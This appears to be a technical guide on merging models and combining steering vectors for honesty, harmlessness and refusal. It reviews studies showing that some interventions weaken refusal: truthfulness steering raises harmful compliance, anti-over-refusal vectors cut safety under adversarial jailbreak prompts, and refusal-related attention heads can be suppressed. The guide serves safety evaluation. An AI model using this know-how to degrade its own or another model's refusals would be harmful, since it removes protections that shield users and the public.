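3. Two large matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1, drawn independently at random, are very likely to be nearly orthogonal to each other when each is treated as one long vector.

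The last step is the weakest because real updates aren't random draws. They start from the same model and often come from training on similar images. Measurements still support the conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP produced several pairs of task vectors with high cosine similarity, and OrthoReg brought the similarities much closer to zero.

Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some starting models merge well. They prove, under the linear approximation, that if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, its task vectors will not interfere. Under further assumptions, the columns of such a model's weight matrices will also be orthogonal across tasks. They found that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees, and treat this as a sign of separate features. This is weak evidence, because long random vectors are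 nearly orthogonal too. At this CLIP model's width of 768, the angle between two vectors of random numbers centred on zero is almost always within about 6 degrees of 90. Random weights should therefore show a similar pattern, yet models fine-tuned from them could not be merged at all.

The gains in merged accuracy are firmer evidence. OrthoReg raised the accuracy of ordinary eight-task merges by 2.3 to 4.2 points across the three CLIP versions, and improved linear fine-tuning by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best result, 90.4% on ViT-L/14, came from applying OrthoReg while fine-tuning only the attention layers. In one test, OrthoReg added about 12% to training time, compared with 78% for linear fine-tuning.

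The share of accuracy kept rose much more than accuracy itself, reaching 100% on ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues interpret this as almost no interference. But dividing merged accuracy by the share kept gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy, and by that estimate OrthoReg seems to have made them worse.

| Version and training | Merged accuracy | Share kept | Implied accuracy of separate models |
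|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | about 91% |
| ViT-B/32, OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | about 78% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | about 94% |
| ViT-L/14, OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | about 88% |

Much of the apparent fall in interference therefore comes from the separate models being weaker, which leaves less performance that a merge can reduce. The merged models did improve, so this may be a good trade for a team that will only use the merge. The weakening would matter for safety if the affected skill were refusal.

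The results also can't show that the angles caused the improvement, because the penalty changes the lengths of the updates too. OrthoReg did not always help. When the researchers trained only small add-on matrices in the MLP layers, it changed merged accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.8 points.

### Strict orthogonality without separation of meaning

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested orthogonality more directly. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose output is added to a layer's output. The researchers trained one adapter for each of 30 visual concepts, using the image generator SDXL. They then combined the adapters in pairs to generate images that should contain both concepts.

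Orthogonal Monte Carlo dropout randomly divides the entries of a layer's output between the adapters. With two adapters and equal shares, each entry comes from only one adapter, and the method doubles it to compensate for the half of the entries that each adapter loses. For example, adapter outputs of (3, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 5, 1, 3) could become (6, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 6). No position is non-zero in both lists, so the two are exactly orthogonal, however similar the original outputs were.

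Randomly discarding entries might affect the images by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary dropout, which discards half of each adapter's entries too but chooses them independently, so the adapters can still overlap. They tested plain addition as well. Each method produced 1,740 images, four for each of the 435 concept pairs. Five people voted on which of two images better represented both concepts.

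Orthogonal dropout beat ordinary dropout in 52.7% of comparisons, a small edge that may just reflect its slightly better image quality. Plain addition beat orthogonal dropout in 81.3% of comparisons and ordinary dropout in 84.0%, and it scored highest on five automated measures of image quality. The images from all three methods were very similar in meaning, according to an automated comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality brought no tangible benefit here, and that some overlap between adapters may even improve the image.

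Orthogonality may have made so little difference because of how the method is designed. The method makes the adapters' contributions orthogonal in every random draw, but averaged over the draws, each adapter contributes exactly what it would under plain addition, much as DARE preserves the expected value of each update. The next layer also mixes the entries together again.

### Whether the two results conflict

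The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues changed how the models were trained, then scored the merged model on eight labelled image datasets. Zhang and colleagues took finished adapters, removed the overlap between their outputs at each layer and asked people whether both concepts appeared in the same image. Training towards orthogonality could therefore improve the first kind of score even if imposing it afterwards does nothing for the second.

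Weight disentanglement assumes that each input belongs to one task. This is true when the tasks are recognizing cars and recognizing handwritten digits, but generating an image of a particular dog in a particular style requires the dog adapter and the style adapter at once. Combined safety interventions are closer to the second case, because a single dangerous request can call for honesty, harmlessness and refusal together.

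The condition τⱼ·J(x) = 0 also shows why the angle between task vectors can be misleading. For example, in a model with two weights where J(x) = (1, 1) on task 1's inputs, a task 1 vector of (1, 0) moves the output by 1.

| Task 2's vector | Cosine similarity with task 1's vector | Effect on task 1's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.71 | 0 |

The orthogonal vector changes task 1 as much as task 1's own vector does, while the overlapping vector has no effect on it. OrthoReg avoids this problem by assuming that J(x) points roughly along task 1's own vector. In the example, J(x) is at 45 degrees to that vector, and the angle between the task vectors predicts interference incorrectly in both cases.

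### Twenty-eight metrics and 190 pairs

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well angles and other properties predict the success of real merges. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image-classification tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs with five methods: Task Arithmetic, plain weight averaging, TSVM, TIES and DARE. They did this for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They measured success as the share of accuracy a merge kept, averaged over its two tasks.

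Before merging, the researchers computed 28 metrics for each pair. Metrics based on activations and gradients used ten example images per task. They then searched for the weighted sum of metrics that correlated best with the outcome, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful metrics to zero. To test the formula, they left out all 19 pairs involving one task, fitted it on the other 171 and predicted the missing pairs, repeating this for each task.

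The average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.54 on ViT-B/16 and 0.65 on ViT-B/32. Individual methods ranged from 0.45, for Task Arithmetic on ViT-B/16, to 0.70, for weight averaging on ViT-B/32. Squaring the averages suggests that the formula accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the variation among pairs. The formula is therefore useful for deciding which pairs to try first, but its predictions are far too weak to justify approving a merge without testing it.

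The formula also predicts only the order of the pairs. When Zhou and colleagues fitted it to predict the accuracy figures themselves, the correlation fell to about 0.15. A ranking isn't enough to decide whether a merge is safe, because that depends on whether the merge clears a threshold.

To find out which information mattered, the researchers left out one group of metrics at a time.

| Group left out | Metrics | What they compare | Change in correlation, ViT-B/16 | Change in correlation, ViT-B/32 |
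|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-vector geometry | 5 | Angle, distance and relative length of the task vectors | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Effective rank | 7 | How nearly the two vectors reduce to one direction | +0.020 | +0.012 |
| Subspace overlap | 6 | The main patterns in each layer's update | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Activations | 4 | The models' average activations on the same images | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Gradients | 6 | How outputs or errors respond to small changes in weights or images | −0.149 | −0.131 |

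Gradient metrics mattered most by a wide margin. The metric with the largest weight was the distance between the two models' gradients with respect to their weights, and pairs with more distant gradients merged worse. Leaving out the angles and distances between task vectors made almost no difference on average. One likely reason is that a task vector is an accumulation of gradients, so the gradient metrics already contain much of the same information, along with information about how each model responds to actual images.

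The angle between task vectors was a poor predictor even by itself. On ViT-B/16, the correlation between cosine similarity and merging success was between −0.001 and 0.08 for all five methods. Distance was a slightly better predictor, with correlations of −0.07 to −0.21, and had some weight in the combined formula, mainly for TIES and Task Arithmetic. For TIES on ViT-B/16, leaving out task-vector geometry lowered the correlation by 0.083. Extreme angles could still be harmful. If most pairs in the experiment had similar angles, the correlation would be weak even if strongly opposed vectors always merged badly.

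No single metric, including the gradient-based ones, reliably predicted merge success across methods. The gradient distances alone had correlations of only −0.06 to −0.32. The best individual predictor, the dot product of the two models' average activations, had a correlation of 0.57 for TSVM but −0.08 for TIES.

In the combined formula, pairs merged better when the strongest input patterns in their updates overlapped, which counts against the case for orthogonality. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that alignment reduces destructive interference. But on ViT-B/16, the same metric alone had correlations between −0.07 and 0.06, so its positive weight depends on which other metrics are in the formula. The result is a reason to doubt that separate directions are always better, but it isn't strong evidence that overlap helps.

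### From one merging method to another

Zhou and colleagues argue that how well a model merges depends on its partner and the merging method as well as on the model itself. Some earlier work had treated mergeability as a fixed property of the model. They compared the five most heavily weighted metrics in each method's formula on ViT-B/16. Weight averaging, TSVM and DARE shared all five, as did Task Arithmetic and TIES, but the two groups had only two metrics in common. The average overlap across all pairs of methods was 64%.

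A metric that predicts a better merge under one method can predict a worse one under another. On average, the formulas for two methods gave the same sign to 79% of the 28 metrics, but those for TSVM and TIES matched on only 57%. For example, more overlap between the weakest input patterns in the two updates predicted a better merge under TIES and a worse one under TSVM. Many of the weights in these formulas are close to zero, so their signs mean little, but TSVM's weight for this overlap is among its largest.

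For two models, weight averaging is Task Arithmetic with a strength of one half. The two methods gave different results, so Zhou and colleagues must have run Task Arithmetic at another strength. This difference in strength alone changed three of the five leading predictors. A prediction made for one strength may therefore not hold at another, even when the vectors and the merging rule stay the same.

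Gradient distance was the most consistent predictor, with a negative weight for all five methods and both versions of CLIP. Zhou and colleagues suggest using it, together with task-vector distance and the overlap of the strongest input patterns, to screen pairs before choosing a method. They also call good values on these metrics necessary for a successful merge, but correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 allow many exceptions. In a small follow-up experiment, they penalized large gradients during fine-tuning, and the share of accuracy kept rose by only 0.41 points on average.

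All of these results come from pairs of image classifiers, so the same weights may not apply to language models or to merges of three or more models.

### Data as well as angles

A predictor of interference needs to know how the model responds to data, as well as the angle between two edits. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, build this into their measure of interference, in work that continues the OrthoReg research:

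interference of τ on task t = average of ‖τ·J(x)‖² over task t's inputs

The same vector can score near zero on one set of inputs and high on another, and a formula that uses only the two task vectors cannot distinguish these cases. Steering vectors pose the same problem, because the layers after the edit determine its effect on the output.

The choice of data for the penalty matters too. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models with a penalty on how much each task vector would change the outputs on a set of stand-in images. They tried eight sets, ranging from the other tasks' own images to random noise, and estimated how well each set's gradients covered the directions that matter for the tasks being merged. Poorer coverage went with lower merged accuracy (correlation −0.98). Without the two extremes, the other tasks' images and the noise, the correlation weakened to −0.76 across six sets,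 too few to rule out chance.

ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, worked nearly as well as the other tasks' own data, so a predictor may not need examples from the exact task, but it does need examples that make the model respond in similar ways. For a merge meant to keep a model safe, a sample of ordinary questions could miss interference that appears only on dangerous requests.

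## Measure each steering vector alone on every safety outcome

Before combining steering vectors, an engineer can run each one alone and measure its effect on every outcome the combination is meant to protect. The results go into a table with one row per vector and one column per outcome, where each cell holds the change from the unsteered model. In each row, one cell shows the vector's effect on the outcome it was designed to change, and the others show its spillover onto the remaining outcomes.

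A stack for honesty, harmlessness and refusal needs at least six columns.

| Outcome | Example of a test | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | MASK | Whether the model states what it believes when pressed to say something false |
| Harmful compliance | StrongREJECT | How many harmful requests the model answers |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process |
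| Bias | BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
| Capability | MMLU and GSM8K | Knowledge and school mathematics |
| Coherence | Rating by another model | Fluency, structure and grammar |

Each vector needs a row for every strength tested, because spillover can change abruptly as the strength rises. Three vectors at four strengths each, plus the unsteered model, make 13 rows.

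The effect of steering towards behaviour A on behaviour B cannot be inferred from the effect of steering towards B on A. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these effects for 67 behaviours on three models, and finds that steering towards A may strengthen B while steering towards B weakens A. Angles between the vectors explain at most 23% of these effects, so they cannot replace the measurements.

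### One row, filled in

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured most of these safety outcomes for a refusal intervention on the small model Phi-3 Mini. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list, here of 24,576. The researchers found a feature that was active when the model refused a dangerous request, and held it at 10 or 12. For comparison, they tried a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

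| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 53.8 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The intervention works well on the outcome it targets, but its results on the other outcomes in the row are bad. Although over-refusal was to be expected, the damage to knowledge and mathematics was less predictable. Refusals don't explain that damage, because the steered model never refused a benchmark question.

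The refusal figures in the table come from WildGuard, which includes adversarial requests. On XSTest, the other over-refusal test, the feature held at 10 caused fewer wrong refusals than the system prompt did (36.4% versus 55.2%), the reverse of the WildGuard result. One benchmark per column is therefore too few. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), an audit of vectors that engineers apply during fine-tuning, uses three safety benchmarks and includes whether they agree among its research questions.

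### SteeringSafety

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of spillover. It tests five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets.

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Removes the component at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Sets the component to its average over the negative examples |
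| CAA | Difference of means on two-choice questions | Adds the vector after the user's instruction |
| PCA | Main axis of variation among activations | Adds the vector at every token |
| LAT | Main axis of variation among differences between random pairs of activations | Adds vectors at a series of layers |

The datasets cover seven "perspectives": harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviours include sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and the subtle distortion of a user's opinion. Normative judgement covers everyday morality and political views. The researchers steered separately towards less hallucination, less bias and more harmfulness, and each time measured the effect on everything else the datasets cover.

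They call spillover entanglement and summarise it in one number:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the datasets outside the target perspective)

The entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 if the score on one of four datasets changes by 20 points and the others don't change, and it is also 10 if all four scores change by 10 points. Squaring also makes an improvement count as much as a loss. The number is useful for comparing methods, but anyone choosing which steering vectors to combine needs the separate result for each vector on each dataset.

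Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever perspective the researchers steered. The highest entanglement for a perspective exceeded 10% on Llama and was around 5% on the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2% on all three. The worst degradation of a social behaviour reached 76%. A team that tested only reasoning would have missed almost all of these effects. Chance may account for part of the smaller figures, because each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts and squaring the changes keeps random rises and falls from cancelling out.

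Side effects also depended on the model and the steering method. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Making the models more compliant with harmful requests seriously worsened explicit bias and moral judgement on Llama but barely changed them on Qwen. On Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced unsupported claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while CAA increased them. Each row in the table therefore describes one vector applied in one way to one model, and an engineer can't assume the same results for a different vector, method or model.

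Siu and colleagues divide each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. For harmfulness, ACE had ratios of 6.0 to 9.4. For hallucination, only two of the fifteen combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1, and four, all on Gemma, were negative. Because entanglement is never below zero, a negative ratio means that steering made the target itself worse, though Siu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that side effects outweigh the benefit.

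By default, the researchers discarded any direction that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. They also tried gating, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activation resembles a chosen pattern. For harmfulness, gating gave the full effect of unfiltered steering while keeping entanglement near the filtered level. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set the gate's threshold. Gating also didn't always prevent side effects. On Llama, gated steering against hallucination left the model partly jailbroken, more explicitly biased and less moral.

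These results show how common spillover is, but they can't be used to predict the row for a refusal vector. The harmfulness experiments steered the models towards compliance, and steering the other way may not produce opposite side effects. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens and weren't scored for coherence. On political questions, about two thirds of the steered Llama model's answers weren't valid choices, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The table should have a separate column for invalid answers, since a user would see them.

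Siu and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and described the ranking of methods as stable, but some individual ratios changed with model size. For DIM steering against bias, the ratio was −2.67 on the smallest model, 0.53 on the middle one and 6.76 on the largest. Tests on a small model can suggest which spillovers to look for, but the figures in the table have to come from the model that will be deployed.

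### Raising truthfulness can weaken refusal

One spillover is directly relevant to stacks that combine honesty and refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction for hallucination in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning a very small add-on with questions paired with wrong answers. They then steered the model in the opposite direction, towards truthful answers. Two existing methods for improving truthfulness also raised harmful compliance in their tests.

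| Strength towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to a strength of 2, both outcomes barely change. At 3, accuracy is up by about 6 points, but the model answers more than a quarter of the harmful requests in one test and two fifths in the other. No strength in this table gives a useful gain in truthfulness with only a small loss of safety. An engineer who tested only strengths 1 and 2 would have recorded a spillover of a point or two.

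Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to shared attention heads. A transformer's attention step consists of many heads, each of which brings in its own selection of information from earlier tokens. To score a head, they switched it off and measured how much less likely the model became to give a wrong answer and a right one:

score = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

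A positive score means the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers scored the heads again with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers. Many of the heads that supported hallucination also supported refusal, and truthfulness steering reduced the activity of both groups. When the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, harmful compliance rose sharply. This is good evidence that refusal depends on those heads, but weaker evidence that truthfulness steering weakens refusal mainly through them, because the steering direction could also act through other parts of the model.

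Their remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to pick out the refusal features in the shared heads, leaving aside any that also track hallucination. The remaining features span a small set of directions, called a subspace. At each training step, the method removes from the gradient g the part that lies in this subspace:

new gradient = g − (projection of g onto the refusal subspace)

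The researchers fine-tuned Llama on commonsense questions and compared the method with ordinary LoRA, which also trains a small add-on.

| Version | Average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance with 10% harmful training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.2% | 0.8% | not applicable |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 55.2% |
| LoRA replaced by the protected method | 75.1% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

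The method preserved refusal while lowering accuracy by about one point, and it still worked well when a tenth of the training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests. But the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can become much more truthful and still refuse. The method also changes how a model is trained, so we can't assume it would preserve refusal when a truthfulness vector is added at run time.

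### Honesty steering tested alone

TruthfulQA measures accuracy rather than honesty, so an honesty vector might not have the same spillover as steering for truthfulness. Herbster and colleagues ran the strongest test of an honesty vector alone, on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B.

One study compared ordinary addition with two methods that leave most tokens unchanged. Both methods measure a token's component along the honesty direction and change it only if it is below a threshold. One method sets a low component to a target value, and the other reflects it across the threshold. With a threshold of 3 and a target of 5, a component of 2 becomes 5 under the first method and 4 under the second. Both methods leave a component of 4 unchanged.

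Setting the component raised Llama's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflecting it raised the score to 75.5%. Setting the component also raised the score from 46.2% to 79.4% on a copy of Llama that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made less honest.

Ordinary addition harmed capability on all three tests, one of knowledge and two of conversation. Reflection preserved capability best. Setting the component preserved it on Qwen but not on Llama, where activations for neutral text lay around or below the honesty threshold, so the method kept altering tokens unrelated to dishonesty. Addition also caused the most repetition in longer conversations, which a test of single replies would not reveal.

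The honesty vector has good entries for honesty, capability and coherence, but none for harmful compliance, over-refusal or bias. The researchers name refusal as future work. Given what happened with truthfulness, harmful compliance is the first of these to measure before combining this vector with others.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the vector's strength. Plotting the curves for all the safety outcomes together shows whether any strength produces the intended effect without much spillover onto the others.

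For refusal, the two tend to rise together. Joad and colleagues built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly. They steered three models along each of their 11 refusal directions. The table gives the range across the directions.

| Model and strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Prompts handled correctly |
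|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9b, 100 | 92–100% | 93–100% | 49–52% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2.5 | 65–100% | 70–100% | 48–52% |
| Qwen-7B, 15 | 50–97% | 47–100% | 48–54% |

The last column matters most. Steering made the models refuse far more, but it barely changed how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The test is harsher than normal use because the model already gets half of the prompts wrong. The steering strengths in the table are also close to the point where the model refuses everything, so the results don't show whether a lower strength would do better.

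Holding the refusal feature at 10 raised Phi-3's refusal rate by 32 percentage points on harmful requests and 35 on harmless ones. Going from 10 to 12 raised it by only 5 more points on harmful requests but 28 more on harmless ones, and lowered the school mathematics score by 34 points. A team that looked only at compliance with harmful requests when choosing the strength would pick 12.

The curve should extend beyond the strength an engineer plans to use, because overlapping vectors applied together can push the model further than intended. Measurements just above the planned strength give an early idea of what would happen in that case, but they don't replace tests for interaction.

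Curves also depend on the model and task used to measure them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering along refusal directions generally raised refusals, but the size of the effect varied widely across model families and was largest in Llama. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) warns that a steering strength calibrated on single chat replies can be badly wrong when the same model works as an agent. A team building an agent therefore needs curves measured on agent tasks.

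### Spillovers that appear only under attack

A full set of curves can still miss a serious side effect if every harmful request in the test is plainly worded. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides the search for side effects into three checks. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce over-refusal. Robust specificity means that it keeps that related behaviour under adversarial prompts, which people write to get past a model's safeguards.

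The researchers used five methods to steer four models against over-refusal. They included refusals of harmful requests in the training examples so that the vectors would preserve proper refusals. To check robustness, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prompts. These are the results for difference of means, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on adversarial ones |
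|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, this vector passes the ordinary checks. It reduces over-refusal, lowers safety on plain requests by 4 points and causes no significant loss of fluency, knowledge or mathematics. But it halves safety under adversarial prompts. Across the five methods, the relative loss of safety under these prompts was 35% to 55% on that model. The other models lost less, but every method made every model less robust.

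One of the five methods orthogonalises the over-refusal vector against a vector for proper refusal. With this method, safety on plain requests improved or fell by no more than 3 points, but safety under adversarial prompts still fell by 9 to 25 points.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason. When they plotted Qwen's activations in two dimensions, harmful requests in adversarial form lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer the harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones. The plot covers one layer of one model, so the explanation is tentative, but it fits the results. It also suggests that anything that makes a model more willing to answer could have the same effect, not only vectors against over-refusal.

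The harmful compliance column therefore needs two entries, one for plain requests and one for adversarial ones. The second should include attacks that were not used to choose the vector or its strength, because tuning against known attacks may improve the score without protecting the model from new ones.

### Telling an unreliable vector from a conflict

A vector that does badly in a stack may be unreliable even when used alone, so the other vectors aren't necessarily the cause. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors with a positive average effect still moved 29% to 43% of test samples in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt used to make the vector.

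Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the examples from which a vector is made. He built vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each example is a question with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, so each gives its own activation difference d. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and the check measures how well they agree with it:

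agreement = average of the cosine similarity between d and v, over all examples

Suppose two examples give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which points the same way, but the agreement is only 0.32. Someone who saw only the averages would find both vectors equally sensible and couldn't tell that the second describes neither of its examples well.

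Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer samples moved in the wrong direction. Braun gives no passing threshold, and the tests used two-choice questions on an old model, so the check is better for comparing candidate vectors than for approving one. Some agreement also arises by chance, because every example contributes to the average. For n unrelated differences in a space with as many dimensions as a model's, chance agreement is about 1/√n, or 0.06 with 250 examples and 0.18 with 32.

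The check needs matched pairs. A refusal vector built from separate lists of harmful and harmless instructions has none, but Braun found a second predictor that works without them. It takes each activation's component along v and compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = (difference between the two groups' averages) ÷ √(average of their variances)

Suppose the groups average 5 and 2. If both have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap. If both have a standard deviation of 3, d′ is 1 and many harmless instructions look like harmful ones. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

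Too few examples can also make a vector unreliable, but that is easy to fix. Most of Braun's vectors made from about 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector made from 500 pairs. An engineer can check for this problem by making the vector twice, from different halves of the data. If the two versions differ, more examples may help. If they match but agreement is still low, more data will only give a more precise estimate of a direction that doesn't fit the behaviour.

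Engineers need results for individual prompts as well as averages to tell whether failures in a finished stack come from an unreliable vector or a conflict between vectors. Suppose an honesty vector alone makes responses less honest on 40% of test prompts, and the figure is 43% after a refusal vector is added. Most of those failures would have happened anyway, and the remedy is a better honesty vector. If the figure rises from 5% to 43%, the honesty vector was reliable on its own, and adding the refusal vector caused most of the failures.

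## Compare the vectors' lengths and angles

Comparing the vectors' lengths and angles requires no model replies, whereas measuring each vector alone takes thousands. At each layer where the engineer plans to steer, they compute the length of every vector and the cosine similarity of every pair. Three vectors at five layers give 15 lengths and 15 cosines. If the engineer adds the vectors at different layers, they should also compare each one with those added later, because earlier vectors stay in the residual stream.

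### From angles to a predicted push

Lengths and cosines together determine how hard a stack pushes along each vector's direction. Let s be the size of a vector's push, which is its strength times its length. For the first vector in a stack:

push along direction 1 = s₁ + s₂ × cos(1, 2) + s₃ × cos(1, 3) + …

Suppose a refusal vector and an honesty vector both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.3, and an engineer adds each at strength 8. The push along the refusal direction is 8 + 8 × (−0.3) = 5.6, which is 30% less than the refusal vector would give alone. The push along the honesty direction falls by the same amount. The engineer can then estimate the remaining effect on refusal by reading the refusal vector's dose-response curve at strength 5.6. The estimate is rough because the combined vectors also push the activation in directions that the curve didn't cover.

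If the pushes are unequal, the weaker vector loses a larger share of its push. Raising the honesty vector's strength to 16 cuts the push along the refusal direction to 3.2, a loss of 60%, while the honesty vector loses only 15%. Unequal lengths have the same effect. The longest of Ghasemi and colleagues' personality vectors was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, and the ratio was still 1.6 in a later layer. With a ratio of 2.8, equal strengths and a cosine of −0.3, the shorter vector would keep only 16% of its push.

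Scaling every vector to the same length makes the interventions equal in size but not in effect. Ogasawara and colleagues note that different vectors can have wildly different effects at the same nominal strength. They also criticise scaling all vectors to the group's average length, because adding one trait to the set then changes how strongly the others steer.

A steering vector's direction matters more than its length alone. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) tested this on Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Four random vectors, scaled to the same length as the emotion vectors, left the emotion in Moshi's voice almost unchanged. A classifier gave its speech a 60% probability of being neutral without steering and 53% to 60% with the random vectors, but at most 13% with any of the emotion vectors.

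### What counts as a large cosine

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero, and a typical pair's similarity is about 1/√d above or below zero. For a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, that is a difference of about 0.016. A cosine similarity of 0.1 is therefore more than six times what chance typically produces, although it looks negligible.

Cosines between steering vectors are often much larger than that. They range from −0.45 to 0.46 among the tone vectors of Ghasemi and colleagues, and the cosine between the power-seeking and AI-coordination vectors of Ogasawara and colleagues is 0.87. When two vectors with a cosine of 0.87 are applied with equal pushes, the total push along each is 1.87 times what was intended.

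The 1/√d figure assumes that directions are spread evenly through the space, but a model's activations are not. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that in several Qwen models, activations for even unrelated questions had an average cosine similarity above 0.90. A difference of means removes most of what activations share, but the remaining variation can still be concentrated in a few directions. If it were spread equally over only 100 directions, the chance level would be 1/√100, or 0.1.

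An engineer can estimate the real chance level by repeatedly splitting ordinary prompts into two random groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting vectors don't represent any concept, so the cosines between them show how much similarity to expect by chance. Another remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses whitening to compare directions for reasoning and safety, and reports an average absolute cosine of about 0.13, which it calls modest.

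It also helps to know how similar a vector is to a second version of itself. Kuli had recordings from ten speakers and built each emotion vector twice, once from each half of the group. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprise" vectors from different speakers were nearly as close, at 0.60. The exception was "sad", whose two versions were closer to each other than to any other emotion by a margin of 0.58.

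Those margins matched how well the vectors worked. The sad vector made Moshi sound sad, while the angry vector made it sound more happy than angry. The evidence covers only one model and four emotions, but the comparison takes little work and could also be used on a refusal vector and a harmlessness vector.

Vectors built from the same data can look more alike than they are. About a third of the similarity between Kuli's emotion vectors came from using the same speakers to build both. Two safety vectors built from the same harmless prompts could have the same problem, so an engineer should also compare versions built from separate prompts.

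### Angles change with depth

Results at one layer may not hold at another. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same pair of tone vectors could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The choice of layer therefore determines how the combined vectors overlap, but steering at a single layer doesn't remove the overlap.

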